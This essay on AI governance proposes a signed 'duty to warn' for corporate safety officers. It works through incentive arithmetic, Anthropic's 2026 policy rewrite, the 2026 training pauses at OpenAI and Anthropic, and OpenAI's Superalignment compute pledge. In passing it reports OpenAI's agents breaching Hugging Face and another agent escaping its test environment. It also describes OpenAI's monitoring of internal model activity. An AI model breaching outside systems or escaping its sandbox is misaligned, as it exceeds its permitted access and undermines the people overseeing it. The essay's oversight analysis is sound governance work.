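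In February 2026, Anthropic added more reporting channels and began letting staff ask informally whether something might breach the company's policy. The informal option should help people who aren't sure what they have found. But none of these protections restores lost influence, and a statute mostly helps an officer after dismissal, possibly after years of litigation.

### Why a signature changes the choice

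Better protection makes warning less costly. A regular adequacy statement makes silence more costly, and the argument for it has four premises.

1. The officer knows more than the directors about whether resources suffice.
2. When warnings are optional, silence has many explanations. Resources may be fine, or the officer may not have checked, or may be afraid.
3. When a signed statement is due every quarter, an officer who says nothing has visibly refused to sign, and the directors will ask why.
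4. An officer who signs a false assurance leaves a dated record that someone can later compare with the staff list and the release calendar.

The second premise matters more than it may seem. Imagine 100 quarters, 50 of them with a shortfall, and an officer who warns about one shortfall in five. The board gets 10 warnings and hears nothing in the other 90 quarters, 40 of which have a shortfall. A director who hears nothing should therefore put the chance of a shortfall at 44%, only slightly below the 50% they started with. If a required statement led the officer to admit nine shortfalls in ten, the board would receive 55 statements reporting no shortfall, 5 of them false. The chance of a shortfall when the officer reports none would then be 9%.

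Whether the officer would really admit nine in ten depends on what each choice costs. The figures below are invented.

| Choice | Chance of being penalised | Loss if penalised | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the board | 20% | $5 million | $1.0 million |
| Stay silent, nothing to sign | 5% | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| Sign a false assurance | 30% | $4 million | $1.2 million |

Without a signed statement, staying silent costs $0.9 million less than warning. If a statement is required, the officer can't stay silent unnoticed, and warning costs $0.2 million less than lying. Refusing to sign without saying why would probably cost about as much as warning, since the directors would want an explanation.

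An officer risks more by signing a false statement than by staying silent, because a record makes discovery more likely and a signed falsehood looks worse than an oversight. Warning may also become safer than assumed in the table, because an officer who fills in a compulsory form isn't choosing to start a conflict.

The margin is thin, because lying becomes cheaper again if the chance of discovery falls below 25% or the risk of dismissal rises above 24%. An auditor or somebody else therefore needs to check the statement to keep the chance of discovery high enough. If warnings were optional, the risk of dismissal would have to fall below 2% before warning became cheaper than silence, which no whistleblower law is likely to achieve. Protection and a signature together could plausibly make honesty the officer's best financial choice, and plenty of officers would warn at some cost to themselves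 anyway.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders learn something new from signed statements. In 2002 America's securities regulator ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices hardly reacted. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that the bank holding companies' shares rose. Banks are harder to judge from outside, so a sworn statement may add more information there. The same may be true of a safety department, which is even harder to judge, but investors' reactions are only a rough guide to what a board would learn.

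### Hedging, over-warning and empty posts

An officer under pressure might sign something that isn't quite false, such as "resources remain broadly adequate in light of current priorities". Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked certain capabilities. Under the old version, finding that a model had those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause. Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

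The statement should give the coverage for each resource as a figure, because figures are harder to hedge than adjectives, and then a plain yes or no. If the officer can't tell, that should count as a no. Karnofsky's experience is another reason not to let a "no" halt development automatically.

The opposite danger is that an officer always says no. Suppose strong protection cuts the officer's cost of warning to $0.1 million. If an honest "yes" still has a 5% chance of turning out wrong and costing the officer $4 million, its expected cost is $0.2 million, so the officer is better off warning even when they believe everything is fine. Takáts studied a version of this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), which models banks that are fined for failing to report suspected money laundering. When the fines are excessive, banks report transactions that aren't very suspicious, and investigators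 struggle to find the ones that matter. He suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report.

Instead of paying a monetary fee, a safety officer could be required to show the calculation and what it would cost to close the gap. Fines could be reduced by penalising only officers who knew that the statement was false, so that honest mistakes would go unpunished. English finance officers sometimes issue their notices years into a crisis, which suggests that silence is the more common fault.

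Good candidates might also refuse a job that requires them to sign. They have some reason to worry. In 2014 the US Treasury fined Thomas Haider, former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million for failing to act on outlets linked to fraud. He settled for $250,000 in 2017 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at such companies. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach. The authorities pursued both men for inaction or concealment. The SolarWinds case could discourage candour more, because the regulator tried to use internal warnings as evidence of what the security chief knew.

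Something similar happened to American company directors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased their workload and risk. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009) found that premiums for directors' liability insurance doubled and directors' pay rose. Companies could still fill their boards, which got larger, but they recruited fewer serving executives and more lawyers, consultants and retired executives.

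Frontier developers can easily afford to insure a safety officer against honest mistakes. But far fewer people can judge an AI safety plan than could serve as directors, so a few candidates refusing the job would do more harm. If a candidate declines because the company won't share its budget, the refusal at least reveals something useful about the job.

### Anthropic promises less

If a safety officer tells the board that the company lacks the resources to meet its safety commitments, the board can provide more resources or scale back the commitments. Anthropic's rewrite of its commitments on February 24, 2026, is the clearest example so far of a developer changing what it promised, although no warning from its safety officer was reported beforehand.

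Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge. It kept the safeguards already in use against chemical and biological weapons, but moved stronger protections, including security against theft by state-level attackers, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, the company agreed to set out a roadmap of public goals and report regularly on the risks of its models.

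Anthropic gave three reasons for promising less. First, test results were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might find the strongest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. The RAND research institute had called the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

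The last reason is a lack of time, which no budget could have fixed. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required security by then without a pause, perhaps for years, or something close to it. He thought a pause would do little good while competitors carried on and treated it as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, told Time that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

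Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some said no AI company's safety commitments were now worth anything. In the comments on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and told them to hold the company to it. The old policy did have an escape clause that applied if competitors lacked similar safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign* placed the change in the middle of a dispute with the US military, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for it for about a year.

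Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding, and that dropping the pledge makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. But they already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about limits to commitments that nobody will follow. They worry more that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. Chris Painter of METR also liked the reports, but he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which small concessions add up because no single one causes alarm.

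Anthropic has since restated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Dario Amodei also points out, in the exchange that Zvi reproduces, that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. He thinks the company lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. A company can evidently do more than it has promised, but the public can't rely on that in advance.

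### Would a strict duty speed the retreat?

A duty to warn would probably lead companies to promise less in some cases. A quarterly statement that the company can't meet a commitment forces it to either fund the commitment or delete it, and deleting it costs less than hiring twelve evaluators. Lawyers would also start to read each commitment in a safety framework as something the company may later have to admit it can't meet. Karnofsky's account supports the worry, since people found the old thresholds harder to live with as the consequences looked harsher.

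Promising less would sometimes be an improvement. No amount of effort could have met a promise of security that was "currently not possible", and Karnofsky complains that such goals left the company choosing between long shots and small steps while it hoped for more time. He prefers ambitious but achievable targets, noting that a runner goes faster when chasing a personal record than a world record. His example is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). He thinks the company would never have made its defences against weapons-related misuse as robust without a public goal.

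OpenAI, by contrast, already had the chips to meet its 20% compute pledge and only had to decide to hand them over. If a warning had led the company to cut the pledge to 2%, the figure would have been accurate, but the public would have lost the best argument for giving the safety team more compute.

A promise can do some good even when the company fails to keep it. A developer that promises 500 person-weeks of safety work and delivers 408 does more safety work than one that promises 300 and delivers all of them. The second company is more honest and won't mislead regulators or customers who rely on its word, but its models get less testing. A smaller promise that the company keeps is better if the company couldn't have kept the larger one, or if people were relying on the larger one to make decisions. It is worse if the company could have kept the larger promise but preferred not to pay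 for the work.

The officer can help the board tell these cases apart. In its new policy, Anthropic says it will strive to avoid making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". To apply that test, the officer could list in each adequacy statement every commitment the company has weakened since the last statement, and whether a lack of resources was the reason. The statement should also compare current promises with those of two years earlier. A company that cuts its promised testing by 5% every quarter never makes a large cut, but after eight quarters it promises only 66% of the original amount, and the officer could truthfully have reported adequate resources in every statement along the way.

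Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. A company could still make this kind of promise fairly safely under a strict duty to warn, because an officer could check it against the payroll even if the research failed.

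## What should happen after a warning, and who outside should hear of it?

Once a safety officer has shown that a company promised more than it can deliver, the company has three honest ways to close the gap. It can add resources, do less of the work that the commitment covers, or openly change the commitment.

### Three ways to close a shortfall

The hypothetical department of forty was short 92 person-weeks and 2.5 million GPU-hours over a 12-week quarter. Closing the staffing gap would take about nine more people from the first day, or eighteen if they arrived halfway through. Few companies can hire that fast, so the quickest option is usually to move over the company's own researchers, who already know the models. This may also help by slowing the arrival of new models to test. But training and supervising the researchers uses up some of the time they add.

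Doing less means delaying training, internal use or release. The department supplies 34 person-weeks each week, and about 11 of those would still go to monitoring and incidents during a delay. The remaining 23 would clear the staffing gap in about four weeks, but the compute gap would take at least five. Which stage to delay depends on what the company promised. If it promised to protect a model's weights from theft, postponing the release won't help much, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as training produces them.

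Changing the commitment takes the fewest resources of any response and is the easiest to abuse. The company should publish the new wording before the old deadline passes and admit if a lack of resources was the reason. Otherwise customers and regulators will keep relying on a promise the company has privately given up.

### Why doing nothing can't be an option

If directors can thank the officer and carry on, they will probably do so in most quarters, because it is the only response that requires them to give nothing up that quarter. The officer takes a risk with each warning and will soon notice that nothing follows. The rules for English councils have this weakness. After a warning, councillors must meet before the spending freeze ends, but they can leave the budget gap open.

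If the directors sincerely think the officer's estimate is wrong, they should be free to reject it, provided they record their own figure and let someone independent check both. They are then making a decision about the facts, which someone can test later against the record.

After a warning, work should stop automatically only if the board misses its deadline for a decision. Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests that automatic consequences would discourage warnings. Waiting until the deadline also gives the directors time to ask questions.

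### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both added resources and did less in 2026, so these responses are possible even in a race.

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from scored attempts, for models it planned to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and tighter security caused "significant costs and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes: the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't want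 people to see the measures as simply a reaction to the breach.

Sam Altman said, in an interview that Zvi quotes, "We've shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. He didn't say how much, or which teams lost it. OpenAI did publish one figure for its expanded monitoring, which adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that this isn't 20% of everything OpenAI's models do internally. If the monitored activity used a tenth of the company's compute, the monitoring would use another 2% of the total. The monitoring is also a new commitment, so it increases the compute OpenAI needs for safety as well as the compute it allocates, and doesn't close any older gap between them.

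The new monitoring also needs staff. When an alert suggests a serious breach, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Keeping one qualified person on duty at all hours takes about five full-time staff. A safety officer would want to know whether those five were newly hired or moved from other work.

OpenAI may have been cutting safety staff that same summer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company described the cuts as part of a "streamlining process" before its own share sale. In Constantin's article, a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Without total staff numbers, outsiders can't tell whether safety work gained or lost people overall.

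Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's largest reported shift in his November 30 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2". The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" to help improve later ones. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others.

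After leave and overhead, a hundred people can do about 510 person-weeks of work in six weeks, more than the invented department needs for a whole quarter. The real gain would be smaller because newcomers have to learn the work. The move nearly doubled Anthropic's safety staff if Glass.ai's count of 119 was close to correct. Anthropic said that count was much too low, in which case the proportional increase was smaller.

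Anthropic also did less at the later stages. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept updating its top models that autumn, so nobody can check the pause without a precise statement of what it covers.

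| When | What the company did | Cause it gave | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Paused some training; moved compute to alignment and monitoring | Hugging Face breach; Astra's hacking ability | How much compute moved, and from where |
| September, OpenAI | Paused training again | Another agent's escape from its test environment | Whether safety teams gained anything |
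| Before November 30, Anthropic | Moved dozens of technical staff | None reported | Who moved, and for how long |
| November 30, Anthropic | Announced a six-week delay; began moving over 100 more staff | A higher standard of its own | The original start date and the size of the teams |

### Incidents, letters and warnings

OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents, but Anthropic's delay didn't, according to Amodei. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the company would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". This is close to what a duty to warn is meant to produce, because the company noticed that it fell short of a standard and waited before starting the work. However, there is no account of who noticed. Jared Kaplan may have reported a shortfall to the board, or Amodei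 may have decided on his own.

Kaplan signed one public warning, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", along with more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies. It asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter. But the incidents had prompted the letter, and it was about the pace of the industry as a whole. I found no case in 2026 in which a developer said it had moved staff or compute because its safety officer reported a shortage.

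Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that outsiders never saw the original November date or the plan behind it, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the delay were a sham. That is possible, but an employee would have to take the risks that a duty to warn is supposed to reduce.

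### What each audience could do

An embedded evaluator works inside the company but for somebody else. Amodei's essay describes evaluators with "employee-like access", which would presumably let them see staff lists and release calendars. Anthropic committed to this first and OpenAI followed. But Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. Elsewhere, he describes OpenAI's arrangement as "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

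Anthropic has shown that it can let outsiders measure its operations. It invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR could also have counted the safety team's evaluators and GPU-hours. If models arrive twice as fast and each takes as long to test as before, the team needs twice the evaluation time, so outside reviewers should measure its resources along with the pace of development.

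Auditors have less day-to-day access but can compare companies. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that each large developer hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. According to The Decoder, a system would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. This arrangement would also help with checking whether a company has the resources to meet its safety commitments, provided the evaluator's instructions cover next quarter's plan as well as last quarter's tests.

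Regulators are the only audience that could force a company to act. Amodei wants them to be able to block releases, training and internal use, and says voluntary commitments aren't enough. In an essay, OpenAI promises to withhold further scaling when necessary but also calls for broader interventions. Neither proposal, as reported, would have regulators receive companies' safety budgets. A regulator could keep such a budget confidential, much as Canada's Superintendent does with an actuary's report.

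Investors learned of Anthropic's delay five weeks before the essay. Tech Trenches quotes the share prospectus filed on October 26, in which Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic added in the risk section that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical, believes that Anthropic changed something. But investors mainly want to know what the delay will cost them, and the quoted passages don't cover how many people the safety work needed or had.

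It is also unclear whether investors punish caution. Heath expected a strong market reaction if a listed company paused as OpenAI had. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports and updates to its safety roadmap. METR reviewed the reasoning in a Risk Report and, by Zvi's account, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. That is a useful check on the conclusion, but it doesn't establish whether the teams had the resources to do everything the company had promised. The roadmap gives more information about resources. In May, Anthropic explained that it had postponed one security goal to use the resources on another, though it didn't say how many people that involved.

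Developers have published changes and percentages but no totals, so nobody can work out coverage. Amodei said how many staff had moved, but not how many were already there. OpenAI gave a figure of 20% without disclosing the total.

### What disclosure would cost

A company can easily game a published coverage figure by lowering its estimate of what a test needs until coverage reaches 100%. Zvi thinks companies could game risk reports too. The best defence is probably to publish the main assumptions and have an embedded evaluator check them.

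Outside checks matter because companies' own test results can mislead even without dishonesty. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that developers' published evaluations may not have represented how the models were used (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said that models inside the companies sometimes run without the safeguards that customers see. An officer could report that every test had been run on the public version when nobody had budgeted for testing the internal one.

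Secrecy is easier to justify for some information than for other information. Publishing a release calendar would help competitors, and disclosing that weight security has 60% of the staff it needs would help thieves. A staffing percentage for evaluations would reveal much less. The company could report a security shortfall to its evaluator at once and to the public after closing the gap. Anthropic has done something similar with software flaws, fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its systems before announcing that it had found them.

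I worry more about candour, because an officer who expects their memo to be made public will write a vaguer one, with help from lawyers. The public should therefore get the figures and the company's response, while the memo goes only to the board, the evaluator and, if necessary, a regulator. Some candour would still be lost, but an evaluator who has the original can at least object if the published version differs from it.

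### A model duty

In the draft below, day 0 is the day the company sets a budget, adds a model to the release calendar, moves a safety deadline, refuses a request for safety resources or announces a new safety commitment.

1. By day 7, the officer recalculates. If any resource falls below 100% of the need, or a commitment has no cost estimate, the officer sends a signed report to the chief executive, the board safety committee and the embedded evaluator. It gives a range, the assumptions and the cost of closing the gap. The company then adds no models to the release calendar until the committee decides, unless the officer agrees in writing.
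2. By day 14, the chief executive answers in writing with a plan to add resources, do less or change the commitment, or disputes the estimate with other figures.
3. By day 28, the committee hears the officer in private and chooses a response. If it rejects the estimate, it records its own, and the evaluator checks both within 30 days.
4. If the committee hasn't decided by day 28, the work that the commitment covers stops until it does.
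5. Within 30 days of the decision, the officer reports whether the company has delivered the resources, begun the delay or published the new wording. If it hasn't, the work stops as in step 4.
6. By day 35, a regulator receives the report if the committee missed its deadline or rejected the estimate. By day 90, the company publishes the coverage for each resource and what it did about any gap, except for details that would help a thief.

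The signed adequacy statement is still due every quarter, whether or not anything has triggered a report. A small gap needn't take much time, because the chief executive can lend two engineers in the first fortnight and the committee can confirm the arrangement. If a release is due before day 28, the officer can place a temporary hold on it.

The committee has 21 days after the report, the same as an English council. The evaluator is the first outsider to hear, because they are already bound by a confidentiality agreement and can check the figures while there is still time to act. If no regulator has the authority to receive such a report, the company should publish the coverage figures on day 35 instead. Otherwise, step 6 would give a stubborn committee another eight weeks.

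### The Superalignment case, month by month

The test assumes that Jan Leike is the safety officer, that OpenAI sets budgets at the start of each quarter, and that the full board acts as the committee, because OpenAI had no safety committee until May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that requests for chips were refused, but accounts differ on when the shortage began, so the timing of the first refusal here is a guess.

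| Month | What happened | What the duty would have added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI pledges 20% of its compute over four years | By July 12, Leike reports that the pledge has no yearly schedule; by August 2, the board sets one |
| August–September | The team asks for extra chips; its superiors refuse | Each refusal triggers a check against the schedule |
| October | Budget round | Report by October 8; decision by October 29 |
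| November | The board fires Altman, who returns; Sutskever leaves the board | Leike's check on delivery, due by November 28, reaches the remaining and new directors |
| December | The team publishes its experiments | By December 30, OpenAI publishes October's coverage |
| January–March 2024 | The shortage continues | Second report by January 8; decision by January 29; check by February 28 |
| April | Budget round | Third report by April 8; decision by April 29 |
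| May | Leike resigns; OpenAI breaks up the team | OpenAI has to say who will use the rest of the compute, or withdraw the pledge |

The July report would probably have mattered most. The New Yorker reported that the team was allocated 1% to 2%. If that was a yearly share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, coverage would have been 20% to 40% had the board scheduled 5% a year, and 5% to 10% had it read the pledge as 20% every year. But under a schedule of 2% a year for three years and 14% in the fourth, coverage would have been 50% to 100%, and the officer might have had nothing to report.

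With an even schedule, the October report would have shown a gap too large to blame on optimistic estimates. The directors would have had to choose by October 29, some weeks before they fired Altman, whether to order the chips, delay other work, or tell the public that a pledge less than four months old was already too expensive. I think OpenAI would have found at least some chips to avoid that announcement, though a company-wide shortage would have made this harder.

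After November, the duty would have partly made up for the loss of Sutskever's influence, because Leike's reports would still have gone to the directors. The public would also have seen a coverage figure by December 30, four and a half months before Leike's posts. No one can know whether the extra compute would have produced better research.

Step 4 exposes a problem with the pledge, which covered a research programme and wasn't attached to any model. If the board had missed its deadline, it wouldn't have been obvious what had to stop, so the board would have needed to decide that in July. A sensible choice would have been to close the pool of "flex" compute to every other team until Superalignment had its scheduled share. Bob McGrew would then have had to refuse the other teams' requests, and some of them would have backed the safety team to get the pool reopened.

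Management could still have got its way. In July it could have persuaded the board to leave most of the compute until the fourth year. It could also have argued that other teams' safety work counted towards the 20%, as OpenAI later told senators. The usage logs couldn't have settled that question, because it depends on what the board meant by the pledge. Altman was a director for most of this period, so the draft needs a rule that nobody who set the budget votes on the response. Even then, directors who had just lived through his firing and return might not have wanted to overrule him about compute.

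They could also have used the third response. In January 2024 the board could have voted to cut the pledge from 20% to 2% and published the change. Leike's team would not have gained any compute, but he and the public would have known in January not to expect more.
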